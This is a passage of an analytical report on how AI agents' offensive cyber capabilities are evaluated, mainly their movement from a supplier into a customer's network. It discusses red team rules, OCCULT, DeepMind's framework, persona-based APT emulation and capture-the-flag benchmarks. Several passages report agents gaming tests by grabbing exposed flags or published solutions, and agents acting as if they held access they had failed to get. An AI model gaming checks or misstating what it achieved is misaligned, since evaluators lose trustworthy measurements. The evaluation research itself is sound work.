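When failures cluster in the same runs, the completion rate is higher than simple multiplication suggests. Suppose an agent succeeds at every step on half of the test networks and at 80% of steps on the other half, where failures are independent. Its average is still 90% per step, but it completes about 55% of runs: all of the first half and about 11% of the second. In the extreme case, it succeeds at every step in 90% of runs and fails at every step in the rest, so its completion rate is 90%.

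Failures can also be spread across runs. If every run contains exactly one failure, and each of the ten steps is equally likely to be the one that fails, the agent succeeds at each step 90% of the time but never completes the chain. An average success rate of 90% over ten steps is therefore compatible with any completion rate from zero to 90%.

Leg-ups make the calculation even less reliable. An agent that receives one starts the next step from a position the testers have prepared. If it had got there by itself, it might have alerted someone or learned something useful on the way, so its success rate on later steps could be too high or too low. Evaluators can avoid the problem by counting the runs that reach the end without help.

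A normal red team exercise includes very few runs. If a team has a 35% chance of completing each of three independent scenarios, it will complete none about 27% of the time. A single success or failure is therefore weak evidence of how good a team is. AI agents are much easier to measure in this respect because evaluators can reset a simulated network and run the same agent dozens of times.

### Consent and scope

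The owner of the systems agrees in advance on what a red team may attack, when and how. The ECB notes that acting under contract and with the tested firm's full consent removes many but not all of the legal concerns. The European Commission forbids testers from including out-of-scope systems without authorization. It also requires "scope and date kill switches", which stop the testers' tools from working outside the agreed systems and dates.

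A company can consent only for itself, so its suppliers and customers are usually out of scope. Suppose a red team testing a supplier finds a credential for a customer's network. A real intruder would try it, but the red team has to stop and report it unless the customer has also agreed to the test.

The ECB asks testers to describe what else they could have done with a real attacker's time and resources, so a possible crossing can still appear in the report as expert opinion. But nobody has observed whether the customer's systems would have accepted the credential or its security staff would have noticed. It would be wrong to score this as either a successful or a failed crossing, since the testers stopped for legal reasons.

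The customer can test only its own side, as in the menuPass plan. Testers therefore practice breaking into suppliers and moving around inside customers, but seldom practice getting from one to the other. The ECB's account of how testers move after breaking in is consistent with this, since its example is "hopping" between internal systems. Because ordinary red team exercises produce few scored crossings between organizations, the absence of crossings from reports is not evidence that crossing is difficult.

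### Outside providers and pooled tests

European banks outsource so much of their technology that a test confined to their own computers could miss important systems, so the European rules involve outside providers too. Under the European Commission's standards, a bank must list the systems that support each critical function it puts in scope, and state which ones it outsources and to whom. A provider's staff can join the control team that manages the test, or be part of the blue team and know nothing about it. The ECB recommends that contracts with providers allow testing on the provider's infrastructure, and that firms without such clauses add them to future contracts.

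A provider may have good reason to refuse, because it could have hundreds of clients, and a test for one bank might disrupt services to others or expose their data. Article 26(4) of DORA, a regulation of the European Parliament and Council, allows a bank and its provider to use pooled testing if they reasonably expect a normal test to harm the quality or security of services to customers outside DORA's scope, or the confidentiality of data related to those services. They can then agree in writing that the provider will hire the outside testers itself. One designated financial firm directs the test, and several of the provider's other financial clients take part.

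At least one scenario in a pooled test must include the provider's systems that support the participants' critical functions. Each participating firm makes its own risk assessment. The ECB adds that all participants should use the same testers and must actually depend on common systems. It also recommends keeping the number of parties low because organizing the test can become very complex.

Joint tests, by contrast, cover financial firms that belong to the same group and share systems, or that use the same technology provider within a group. A joint test can cross between legal entities, and even between countries, while staying under common ownership, much like MITRE's 2024 exercise with its two subsidiaries.

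A pooled test is closer to a real test of movement between organizations than anything in MITRE's evaluations. The provider and the banks have different owners, the trust relationships between them exist for business reasons, and each side can have its own defenders. Lack of permission normally prevents this kind of test, but here both sides can give it.

However, the rules do not require testers to move from the provider into a bank. A scenario could end in the provider's systems, or testers could receive a leg-up at the point where they would otherwise have to cross. The ECB mentions scenarios that span several participants but does not specify their route. A pooled test is therefore evidence of a crossing only if its attack paths and leg-ups show that one took place.

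Few people outside the firms and authorities involved will be able to check the findings. The ECB requires code names and strict control over every copy of the red team's report, and authorities may share findings in anonymous form. This secrecy is reasonable, because a report on how to get from a cloud provider into five banks would be very useful to criminals. But people who design tests for AI agents may therefore lack some of the best evidence on movement between organizations. The certificates name any outside providers that took part, so authorities could at least publish how many tests included one.

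New results will also come slowly. The ECB expects a firm to go through a test about once every three years.

### Agreement between red teams

Two equally skilled red teams testing the same bank might reach different flags or judge the same weakness differently. There seems to be little published evidence on how often this happens. The ECB's guidance on red team and blue team reports contains no figures on agreement between teams or between experts rating the same attack.

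Such a study would be difficult to run on a live bank. The first test takes at least 12 weeks, and the bank then fixes the weaknesses the test revealed, so a second team would face a different target and defenders who had learned from the first attack. The ECB describes the tests as "snapshots rather than comprehensive assessments".

The European process includes one check on the red team's judgment. The ECB lets the blue team accept, partly accept, add to or reject each of the red team's findings. The blue team must justify any rejection and discuss it when the two teams review the attack together. This can correct factual mistakes, for instance when the blue team's logs show that it noticed a step the red team thought had gone unseen. But the blue team has already read the red team's conclusions and has its own reputation to protect, so its agreement doesn't show that a second group of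 experts would independently have reached the same view.

Two people with the same logs should rarely disagree about whether the testers reached a flag, but they have more room to disagree about how much skill the attack needed or what the testers could have done with another month. Those parts of a report are therefore probably less reliable. The ECB also calls the red team's analysis of root causes preliminary and based on judgment.

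AI evaluators could measure this disagreement with little effort by keeping a full record of each run, having several experts rate it without seeing one another's ratings, and publishing how often the experts agree. For movement between organizations, the raters should first establish from the logs which account the agent used, who owned the system that accepted it, and whether the agent had found the credential itself. Answering these questions takes much less expert judgment than rating how dangerous the agent is.

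## Tests of AI models built on attack frameworks

In 2024, a team at MITRE began using its experience of emulating human attackers to build tests for language models. Kouremetis, Dotter and colleagues (2025) presented the result in *OCCULT*, the first direct attempt of this kind. Later studies tested longer chains of actions, and one asked AI agents to imitate particular attacker groups. Each design depends on an inference, either that a model that knows a technique can perform it or that an agent that behaves like a dangerous group is as capable as that group.

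### OCCULT's three tests

Red teamers, adversary emulation specialists and AI engineers helped design OCCULT (Offensive Cyber Capability Unified LLM Testing). It classifies each test by the part of an attack covered, the amount of reasoning required and the model's role. The model can advise a person, share control with a tool such as Caldera, or act alone.

The simplest test is a multiple-choice exam, scored by the share of correct answers. A red-teaming expert writes a scenario, and software changes details such as usernames each time so that a model can't rely on memorized answers. *What Lies Beneath the Surface*, a set of slides by Kouremetis, Dotter and Byrne (2024) for the Black Hat security conference, describes a scenario about taking over a company's domain that involves 46 techniques and all 14 tactics then in ATT&CK.

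Another test uses BloodHound, a program that maps a company's accounts, machines and permissions as a graph and finds routes an intruder could take through it. The model receives data on a randomly generated network and tries to answer 12 of BloodHound's standard queries by itself. The scorers count how many items its answer shares with BloodHound's. This makes scoring easy, but a model gets no credit for a route that BloodHound missed.

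In the last test, the model acts in CyberLayer, a network simulator with more than 60 possible actions based on real tools. The task in the slides was to get from one machine to another on a small company network. Each model had 15 runs, and the fewer actions it needed, the better it did.

DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, was the first to answer more than 90% of the exam questions correctly. Cyber Security News' *MITRE Details New Framework OCCULT for Managing AI Security Threats* reports that DeepSeek-R1 scored 91.8% (168 correct answers) on a 183-question version, while OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 85.2%. The article also reports that Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model found 52.5% of the high-value targets on the graph test. In the simulator, a smaller Llama model reached its goal in 8 steps and left 32 traces, while Cohere's Command R+ took 34 steps and left 200.

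OCCULT's low scores are no longer evidence of what current agents can do. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, found that AI as of April 2026 made offensive abilities much more widely available than the language models of 2025 had. OCCULT's design is still worth examining.

### From knowing to performing

OCCULT states, in a passage quoted by SC Media, that "simply testing knowledge recall or memory is insufficient". A multiple-choice exam question describes the situation, shows the model that something in it matters and includes the right answer among the options. An agent on a network instead has to notice a credential among thousands of files, guess what it might open and try it.

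The headline results cannot show how well exam scores predict performance, because they come from different models. DeepSeek-R1's record was on the exam, while the improvements that Kouremetis and colleagues highlight in the simulator were by Llama and Mixtral models. Running the same models through both tests would show whether they rank in the same order. A very low exam score probably does predict poor performance, since a model that doesn't know what an access token is will struggle to use one, but a high score mainly rules out ignorance as the reason for failure.

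The graph test is more relevant to movement between organizations, because an intruder inside a supplier has to work out what each account gives access to. However, the model receives the whole graph at the start, while a real intruder can see only part of the supplier's network and almost nothing of the customer's.

CyberLayer could support a proper test of movement between organizations. According to MITRE's slides, it can simulate anything from a single subnet (a small section of a network) to several enterprises. One sample layout has three separately named government networks, two of them joined by a shared router. However, the separate names do not establish that the networks have different administrators or a trust relationship. The result in the slides is for a single hop inside one company.

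MITRE has since developed the simulator further. In August 2025, two members of the team explained in Infosecurity Magazine's *MITRE* that they were pairing models with Caldera and recording each model's commands, reasoning and effects on the network. They wanted to measure whether an agent succeeded, how well it performed and how visible it was to defenders. They also hoped to set up a community or center for evaluating cyber agents. *CyScenarioBench*, a benchmark from the private firm Irregular, is built around scenarios because the firm argues that isolated tasks don't capture the uncertainty of real campaigns or how their steps depend on one another.

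### DeepMind's search for bottlenecks

Google DeepMind's *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) starts from the attacker's costs. It draws on more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and on Google's records of past incidents. It covers seven typical kinds of attack, chosen for their prevalence, their severity and how much AI might help: phishing, malware, denial of service, interception of communications, two common attacks on websites, and attacks on previously unknown flaws.

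They then looked for bottlenecks, the stages that require the most time, effort or expertise from attackers. They used detailed timelines of real intrusions and asked experts to estimate how demanding each stage was, relative to the others, in past cases. The idea is that AI changes the threat most where it makes a demanding stage easy.

Measuring the time an AI agent saves is a good way to assess how much it helps attackers move between organizations. Suppose an attack takes 100 hours, 70 of which go into finding a way from a supplier into its customer. An agent that removes 90% of the other work saves 27 hours. An agent that only halves the work of getting from the supplier into the customer saves 35 hours, although it would look less impressive on a list of techniques.

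But none of DeepMind's seven kinds of attack is entry through a trusted third party. Rodriguez and colleagues' representative techniques include using valid accounts and finding credentials on a network, but not exploiting trusted relationships. This may be partly because they relied on how common attacks were when choosing what to include. Records of AI misuse show what attackers ask AI for, which is not always what limits them. In Anthropic's data, Guru and colleagues found that only 54 of 832 banned accounts had used AI for lateral movement, but those accounts had an average risk score of 56.4, against 46.8 overall. The score is Anthropic's own and doesn't measure successful attacks. Still, selecting activities mainly by how common they are could easily leave out one of the more worrying ones.

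DeepMind used 50 capture-the-flag challenges from the company Pattern Labs for the benchmark. The challenges were not public, so models were unlikely to have seen them in training. An experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 11 of them: both trivial challenges, 4 of the 8 easy ones, 4 of the 28 medium ones and 1 of the 12 hard ones.

Rodriguez and colleagues also break the results down by skill. The model's success rate was 40% in operational security (avoiding detection and attribution), 30% in malware development, 11.11% in information gathering and 6.25% in exploiting vulnerabilities. They conclude that existing tests overlook evasion, where AI shows significant potential. If each of the 50 challenges belongs to one group, these rates must be 6 of 15, 3 of 10, 1 of 9 and 1 of 16. The groups are small, and they may differ in difficulty. Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that the evasion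 tasks may have been easier for the model because they needed fewer long sequences of exact commands. It is reasonable to call for more testing of evasion, but these results are weak evidence for doing so.

The challenges are also far from a test of movement between organizations. Some take place in simulated networks and require several skills, but the model had only 30 commands per challenge, which leaves little room to explore one company and then another. The framework is meant to score how much a model reduces an attacker's costs, but the results for Gemini are mostly solve rates. Converting those rates into savings requires knowing what the same stage costs a human.

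All the authors worked at Google DeepMind, and they tested a Google model. They judged that it could not give attackers breakthrough capabilities, and its score of 1 in 12 on the hard challenges is consistent with that judgment. But developers have an interest in reaching such conclusions, and Google DeepMind chose the attack types, the challenges and the limit on commands.

### Following a plan and making one

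*Autonomous Adversary* (Mamun, Gaber and colleagues, May 2026) describes a test closer to a real intrusion, in which agents started with a foothold in a simulated company and had to reach a protected file on another machine. The National Research Council of Canada ran the project for the Canadian AI Safety Institute, and the authors, who work there and at the University of Windsor, have no apparent commercial stake in the models.

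The study had two scenarios, a simple one with nine steps and a harder one with ten steps and more moves between machines. Agents worked in one of three modes. In the expert mode, a person wrote the plan and the conditions for completing each step. In the self-planned mode, the agent divided the objective into tasks itself. In the autonomous mode, it also had to scout the network first, without hints. The table shows how many of the tasks in its plan each agent completed.

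| Model | Simple: expert plan | Simple: own plan | Simple: autonomous | Hard: expert plan | Hard: own plan | Hard: autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9/9 | 10/20 | 16/20 | 6/10 | 4/20 | 10/20 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9/9 | 19/20 | 5/20 | 6/10 | 8/20 | 7/20 |
| GPT-5.1 | 9/9 | 6/13 | 2/10 | 5/10 | 2/15 | 3/16 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3/9 | 5/9 | 4/11 | 4/10 | 2/11 | 3/11 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale | 1/9 | 2/10 | none | none | none | none |

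Three models finished the simple chain when given an expert plan. This shows that they could carry out every step in one run, which an exam cannot show. However, they did not have to choose the steps themselves, and no model finished the harder chain even with a plan.

The other columns are harder to interpret because the agents wrote their own task lists. An agent that divides an easy job into ten small tasks will score better than one that counts it as a single task. So a score of 16 out of 20 is not necessarily worse than 9 out of 9, or better than 5 out of 9.

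The results are also the best of several runs. This is a reasonable way to look for the upper limit of an agent's ability, but it hides how often the agent succeeds. If an agent completes a chain in 30% of independent runs, the best of five runs will complete it about 83% of the time.

Another instance of the agent's underlying model judged whether each task was complete. Mamun and colleagues checked every verdict in the expert-plan runs against the logs and confirmed them, but they describe no such check for the other two modes, where the agent had the most freedom to set its own standards. The judge sometimes mistook partial output for success.

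Step scores need careful interpretation because runs with fairly similar scores can differ in whether they achieve their objective. Claude Opus 4.5 completed 19 of its 20 tasks (95%) in the self-planned mode. It failed to obtain the administrator's credentials, apparently the central step, but achieved its objective of reading the protected file by finding another way in. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 16 of 20 tasks (80%) in the autonomous mode, but it failed to obtain those credentials and never reached the file.

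Mamun and colleagues found that agents often failed when they had to obtain a credential and switch to a new identity, which is an important weakness for movement between organizations. Some carried on as if they had privileged access after every attempt to get it had failed. In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.5 spent 29 minutes searching for credentials and found none, then tried an old administrator password on other machines, where it was invalid. Errors from its hosting service partly held back DeepSeek's model, so not every failure reflected a lack of skill.

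The experiment took place within one company domain, so no agent could cross an ownership boundary. The network had some security software but no active defender. In the autonomous mode, the study meets the requirement that the agent find its access itself. The Opus run, which used the self-planned mode, complicates that requirement. The agent reached something its starting account could not, which is one of the two marks of lateral movement that Ho and colleagues used. Whether it also met the other, switching to new credentials, depends on the account behind the alternative route. An evaluator should record this but shouldn't call the run a failure just because the agent reached the file without the expected password.

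### Five personas and two networks

In June 2026, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues asked AI agents to behave like named hacking groups (*Synthetic APTs*). They based the instructions on the ATT&CK pages for three groups linked to Russian intelligence (APT28, APT29 and APT44, also known as Sandworm), the Chinese group APT41, and North Korea's Lazarus Group. Claude Opus 4.6 played all five. An AI defender, either the same model or a smaller one called alias2-mini, had 30 minutes to secure the network before the attacker started.

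Each persona faced each defender once on each of two networks, for a total of 20 runs of about six hours each. The researchers measured how many machines the agent took over, how closely its techniques matched the emulated group's ATT&CK profile, and how long the defender took to notice. A language model drafted the technique matches from the logs, and a person reviewed them.

On the network of a simulated technology company, the agents took over between 2 and 12 machines in every run.

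| Persona | Techniques used that are in the group's profile | Machines taken, Opus 4.6 defending | Machines taken, alias2-mini defending |
|---|---|---|---|
| APT29 | 80% | 3 | 6 |
| APT28 | 71% | 6 | 12 |
| APT41 | 64% | 4 | 11 |
| APT44 | 60% | 2 | 10 |
| Lazarus | 55% | 8 | 10 |

The agent emulating APT29 stuck most closely to its group but took over the fewest machines overall, while the agent emulating Lazarus strayed furthest and tied for the most. With only one run per combination, these results aren't evidence that fidelity makes an agent weaker, but they also don't support the idea that fidelity measures strength.

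Balassone and colleagues call a run a compromise if the attacker gains control of the domain or takes at least three machines by lateral movement, and a successful defense if the attacker gets at most one machine. The run in which APT44 took only two firewalls fits neither definition, but they count it as a compromise. The claim that attackers won all ten runs on this network is therefore slightly too strong.

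The other network is more relevant here because it has two organizations, a healthcare provider and a government agency, with separate accounts, mail systems and firewalls. The defenders won nine of the ten runs, and the tenth was a draw. The agents took over no machines in nine runs and two machines in the remaining run, after the defender's session had ended.

These runs provide almost no information about movement between the two organizations, because the agents hardly ever got into either. They attacked both from the outside, and the firewalls stopped them. The description also includes no business relationship through which one organization would accept the other's credentials, and a single defender watched both organizations.

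*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026), an earlier study of the same network, reports that an AI attacker with no defender took over the whole two-organization network in about 48 hours, compared with 4 hours for the company network. The attacker may have crossed from one organization to the other, but it could also have broken into each separately from the outside, and only the logs could be used to tell which happened.

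Mayoral-Vilches improves on the other studies by including active defenders. Across its scenarios, the paper reports attacker success rates of 41% to 100% without a defending agent and 0% to 55% with one.

Balassone and colleagues conclude that network layout decided the outcomes. Two networks are too few to establish this, because they also differed in other ways. For example, the company network had preset credentials on its security tools, and the researchers call changing those credentials the most effective defensive step.

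Several of the study's authors work for Alias Robotics, which makes the agent harness and alias2-mini, and one works for CYBER RANGES, which supplied the networks and sells such exercises. Both firms benefit if readers believe that AI attackers are formidable and that defenders need AI and realistic networks to practice on. The paper declares no competing interests, which is hard to reconcile with the affiliations it lists. This doesn't make the results wrong, and an early check with another team's harness reproduced two of the personas.

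### Imitating a group and being capable

The percentages in the table measure precision, which is the share of the techniques the agent used that appear in the group's profile. Recall measures how many of the profile's techniques the agent used, as a share of those the network allowed. In this study recall was only 4% to 34%.

Balassone and colleagues say that investigators could plausibly mistake the agents for the real groups, but also that the agents' behavior bore "little resemblance to their assigned profiles". The low recall explains this apparent contradiction. Most of what the agents did was on the groups' lists, but it covered only a small part of them. None of the agents entered by phishing, used custom malware, encrypted its communications with the machines it controlled or covered its tracks, even though some of the groups are known for this kind of care.

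Even the precision figures may overstate how closely the agents imitated their assigned groups. All five personas began with the same three techniques for scanning networks and guessing passwords, which appear in all five groups' profiles. An agent without a persona would have earned credit for these too, but every run used a persona, so the study has no such agent for comparison. Scoring each agent against the other four groups' profiles would also help show whether it imitated its own group specifically. If the APT28 agent matched APT41's profile almost as well as APT28's, it would have imitated attackers in general.

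Fidelity also penalizes an agent that finds a better route. Suppose a group's profile contains 40 techniques and two agents start inside a supplier's systems. The first agent uses 20 techniques, 16 of them from the profile, and never gets into the customer's systems. The second uses 10, only 4 of them from the profile, and reads the customer's records. The first agent still scores higher on both precision (80% to 40%) and recall (40% to 10%).

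Similarly, in 8 of the 10 runs on the company network in the June study, the agents took over a tool that the defenders used to manage their own machines. This was one of the most effective things they did, but it wasn't in any group's profile. Balassone and colleagues say that adaptations like this account for most of the techniques outside the profiles. The agents therefore lost fidelity for exploiting what they found, even though a capable intruder would do the same. An agent also can't earn fidelity for orchestrating an intrusion, because ATT&CK has no entry for it.

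Counting techniques without reference to a group is not a much better measure. In Anthropic's data, the number of techniques an account used had a correlation of only 0.27 with its risk score, so it accounts for about 7% of the variation in scores. The account behind the most serious campaign in the data used 30 techniques, and dozens of medium-risk accounts each used about as many.

Fidelity has legitimate uses. A bank that wants to know whether it would notice APT29 needs an attacker that behaves like APT29, and an agent that succeeds by other methods does not test this. Fidelity was also the right thing to measure in the June study, which was mainly about whether investigators can still identify groups by their methods. An agent that could follow a group's habits closely, including the slow and quiet ones, would also show a kind of control that a count of machines does not measure.

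Departures from a profile can also reveal a flaw in the test. In one of the June runs, an agent's attack crashed the cyber range's console. No real group's profile would include that, because real victims have no such console. The takeover of the defenders' tool is harder to classify because it depended on credentials that the range's designers had left in place. Real companies make that mistake too, though nobody knows how often. A fidelity score doesn't distinguish between these departures, so someone has to examine the unexpected route and judge whether a real company would have left it open.

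## Capture-the-flag results as a stand-in

Tests like the one with hacking-group personas are slow to run, and a person has to review the results. A much quicker and more common test is the capture-the-flag (CTF) challenge, a security puzzle solved by recovering a hidden string called the flag. A puzzle might involve breaking a weak encryption scheme or finding the flaw in a small website. Nobody designed these puzzles to measure movement between organizations, but if good scores on them reliably correlated with that ability, evaluators wouldn't need to build two mock companies.

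### Why evaluators use puzzles

The flag makes scoring almost automatic. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a study of what AI security agents cost to run, describes a typical procedure for Cybench, a set of 40 challenges from four past competitions. The agent submits an answer, a program checks whether it contains the right string, and the score is averaged over three runs. This leaves much less room for disagreement among experts than judging how much skill a red team's attack needed.

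CTFs are also cheap to run. Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026) capped model fees at $3 per attempt in *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, so the fees for their 1,435 attempts came to at most about $4,300.

Capture-the-flag competitions allow AI models to be compared with human players. Anthropic enters its Claude models in public competitions partly because they provide "meaningful baselines". Competition records also show how long people took to solve each puzzle. The first people to solve Cybench's challenges took between 2 minutes and 25 hours, according to *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity*. These times are only a rough guide to how difficult a challenge is for AI. In Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), some models did better on Cybench's hard challenges than on its medium ones.

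Reworr, Petrov and Volkov (2025) report the best-known head-to-head result in *GPT-5 at CTFs*. They entered OpenAI's GPT-5 in three live competitions, and it came 25th of 368 active teams in one of the year's hardest. It solved one cryptography challenge in 35 minutes, while the fastest team took 25 minutes and the median human team took almost six hours. The human times were measured from when the organizers published the challenge, so they include time that teams spent on other puzzles. In August, Pogorelec (2026) reported more recent results from Hack The Box, a company that runs such contests, in *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team*. Teams that used AI solved challenges faster, but the top human team solved more of them.

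These comparisons are getting harder to interpret because the humans use AI too. Reworr and colleagues estimated that at least one in four participants at one 2025 event used it. If a model beats 90% of teams, and many of those teams were using last year's model, the result is a weaker comparison with human skill than it appears.

### Nearly full marks

Early scores were modest. In 2023, according to Milner and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-4 solved 40 of the 100 challenges in InterCode-CTF, the first interactive CTF environment for language agents. The *Catastrophic Cyber Capabilities Benchmark (3CB)* (2024) introduced 15 new challenges covering all 14 tactics then in ATT&CK. Its developers tested 14 models in 80 configurations. The best, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, could do some reconnaissance and exploitation by themselves, while smaller open models failed most of the challenges.

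According to *CT0* (2026), the best systems went from solving under 20% of Cybench's challenges to over 80% in two years of model releases. On a subset of 33 challenges, with three attempts at each, alias3 solved 28 and GPT-5.5 solved 27. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) notes that Anthropic reported pass rates near 100% for Claude Opus 4.6 and described Cybench as "saturated". A test is saturated when the best models score too high for it to distinguish between them.

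The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, has seen the same pattern in its private challenges. No model could complete an expert-level challenge before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. AISI also estimates how long a human expert would take to complete each task in a separate suite of self-contained tasks. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks, estimated at 8 to 12 hours each, on every attempt. AISI now limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the small chunks of text that a model processes, according to its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* Without the limit, models succeed too often for AISI to calculate the task length at which they would start to fail.

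The latest models are stronger still. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes a test, carried out with OpenAI, in which the model solved 20 of 22 small challenges at least once. The model averaged 100% in two of the three skill areas.

Near-perfect scores depend on generous limits. *CT0* also reports results on Cybench divided into 171 guided subtasks. With one attempt at each and a small budget, the strongest comparison model scored 56.1%. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, found that newer models make better use of large budgets, so a test with a fixed small budget can understate their ability by more each year. In *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (2026), which gives partial credit, the strongest of ten agents completed about a third of the benchmark on average, but runs typically lasted only 40 to 60 actions.

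Some capture-the-flag designs are still difficult. BB Arena's *Which AI models can find and prove real vulnerabilities?* has 100 private challenges, each with four stages, and an agent must prove all four to get credit. In late November 2026 the leader, Claude Opus 5, had solved 22. BB Arena sells training material of this kind, so it benefits if its challenges look hard. But the scoring rule is sensible, and it is much closer to chain completion than a single flag is.

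Evaluators could also write harder puzzles. *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (2026) lists the kinds that AI agents still struggled with in the middle of the year, including new mathematical cryptography, unusual program logic and flaws that depend on precise timing. Using these puzzles would again show differences between the best models for a while, but it would probably make CTFs a worse stand-in for movement between organizations, because an intruder who has found a supplier's password for a customer's network needs none of the skills they test.

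The shortage of good tests also matters for policy. In *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests*, Constantin (2026) reported in July that models were becoming too capable for the benchmarks, shortly before an August 1 US deadline for new testing standards.

### One target and one skill

AISI says that even expert-level CTFs "only test specific skills in isolation", whereas real attacks chain dozens of steps across many machines. In Irregular's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 94% on small challenges in simulated network attack but 27% on CyScenarioBench, where it had to carry out a whole multi-stage operation. Its successor, GPT-6 Astra, scored 100% on the small challenges and 59% on CyScenarioBench.

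Small failure rates at each step might account for much of this. Suppose an operation has 20 steps and failures are independent. An agent that succeeds at 94% of steps will finish 29% of its runs, and one that succeeds at 99% will finish 82%. A CTF suite with a few dozen challenges can barely distinguish these agents. Irregular's scenarios may also require planning and recovery that the small challenges don't. The averages alone don't show which explanation matters more.

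The puzzles also tend to end once the agent has broken in, which is when an intruder's work inside a supplier would begin. Milner and colleagues sorted every action their agents took by the stage of the attack. Gathering information made up 52% of the steps. Actions after the break-in, which would include looking for credentials that work elsewhere, made up less than 2%, and most of those were reading the flag.

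### A solution that must exist

A capture-the-flag player knows that the flag exists and that someone has left a way to reach it. An intruder inside a supplier doesn't know whether there is a way into its customers' systems, since the supplier may hold no credential that any of them would accept. The intruder has to decide how long to keep looking, and each extra hour increases the risk of being discovered.

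*CTFExplorer* (2026) makes a related criticism of tests with a single target. Because there is nothing else on the network to investigate, the agent meets few false leads and dead ends, and its score can overstate how well it reasons. *CTFExplorer* instead gives the agent several possible targets and no guidance about which to attack.

In Irregular's FrontierCyber suite, agents get an objective on real, current software or hardware, with no planted flaw to find. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges (38%), although it was almost perfect on the small ones. The gap overstates the effect of a guaranteed solution, because real products are also much harder to break than most puzzles. The strongest agents no longer need a planted route. In every completed run, GPT-6 Astra got through a simulated company network that had none, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*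 (2026).

### No second owner and nobody watching

3CB is probably the most favorable case for using CTFs as a stand-in because it covers every ATT&CK tactic by design. One of its 15 challenges is on lateral movement and requires the agent to use an existing connection to read a file on another machine. This tests a real technique, but the second machine has no separate owner or administrators, and no business relationship explains why it accepts the connection. Cybench's categories, such as cryptography, web security and forensics, don't include trust between organizations.

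Question sets can have the same gap. For *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) wrote 100 realistic questions that an attacker might ask a chatbot and mapped them onto ATT&CK. None fell under Lateral Movement or Initial Access. MITRE files Trusted Relationship under Initial Access, so these are the two tactics under which movement between organizations would most naturally appear.

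Most CTFs also have no defenders, so an agent can try hundreds of wrong approaches without having its account locked. The earlier study by Mayoral-Vilches, in which an AI defender greatly reduced attackers' success, suggests that the lack of defenders inflates scores. On Irregular's small challenges, the average score for finding and exploiting vulnerabilities rose from 85% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 100% with GPT-6 Astra, but the average for evasion rose only from 51% to 52%. An agent with those scores would do very well in an ordinary CTF but might still be caught early by a competent security team. To move from a supplier to its customer, it would have to get past both organizations' security teams.

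### Answers in the training data

After a competition, players usually publish explanations of how they solved each challenge, so a model's training data may include the solutions.

*CTFusion* (2026) tried to measure this by comparing agents' results on old challenges with their results in live competitions. According to figures quoted by Milner and colleagues, agents solved 14.4% of the challenges in NYU CTF Bench, a reused public set, and 6.3% of live ones. Adding web search to an agent raised its score from 12.59% to 24.07%, and several of the flags it submitted came from public solutions. The live challenges may just have been harder, which weakens the first comparison. The second is more convincing because the challenges stayed the same, although web search could also have helped in legitimate ways.

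A newer model had a similar drop on a test of writing exploits. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on the original benchmark and 39% on a version rebuilt without historical vulnerabilities, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. Here too, the new version may be harder for reasons unrelated to memory.

Evaluators can avoid contamination by writing new challenges and keeping some private, as 3CB's developers did with 4 of their 15, or by entering live contests. GPT-5's results in 2025 came from previously unpublished challenges, so memorized solutions cannot explain them. The rise in CTF ability is therefore real, although contamination casts doubt on particular scores.

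### How agents obtained their flags

A correct flag does not show how the agent got it. In the most detailed study of this so far, in August 2026, Milner and colleagues examined attempts by six strong models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 240 challenges from four benchmarks. Their software reconstructed each attempt from its log and counted a solve as genuine if the first real exploitation of the target came before the first appearance of the flag.

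The agents recovered 1,056 flags. Of these, 72.9% followed an attack that the agent carried out. For another 10.9%, the agent deduced the answer, and human reviewers confirmed its reasoning. The remaining 171 flags (16.2%) had neither kind of support.

In 151 of those 171 cases, the flag was exposed somewhere in the challenge environment and the agent came across it without performing the attack. The agent recalled the answer or looked it up in only 17. Careless construction of the challenges therefore causes most of the problem, and publishing fresh challenges would fix only a small part of it.

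The results varied greatly between benchmarks. The table gives the median across the six models.

| Benchmark | Attempts that recovered the flag | Recovered flags with a demonstrated attack | Attempts that went on past the break-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTFTiny | 86% | 86% | 40% |
| Hack The Box | 87% | 81% | 22% |
| InterCode-CTF | 79% | 64% | 23% |
| Cybench | 36% | 62% | 16% |

Cybench's recovery rate is surprisingly low next to the near-perfect scores elsewhere. The $3 limit is one likely reason, and the set-up may be another. In one Cybench attempt that the researchers describe in detail, the agent could not reach the target over the network and found the organizers' published solution instead. Some of the unsupported flags on Cybench may therefore reflect broken challenges as well as weak agents.

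Agents also used the most different techniques on Cybench, a median of nine per attempt, but solved the fewest challenges there. Milner and colleagues interpret this as thrashing. The result is another reason not to treat technique coverage as a measure of ability.

Counting only demonstrated attacks lowered every model's score by 17.4% to 22.6% (apparently percentage points, since 27% of all flags failed this standard). It also changed the order of the models. The correlation between the old and new rankings was 0.60 overall, where 1 would mean no change. On the Hack The Box challenges it was -0.06, so the two rankings were almost unrelated. With six models, the reordering could partly be chance, but it matters to anyone choosing between two models with similar CTF scores.

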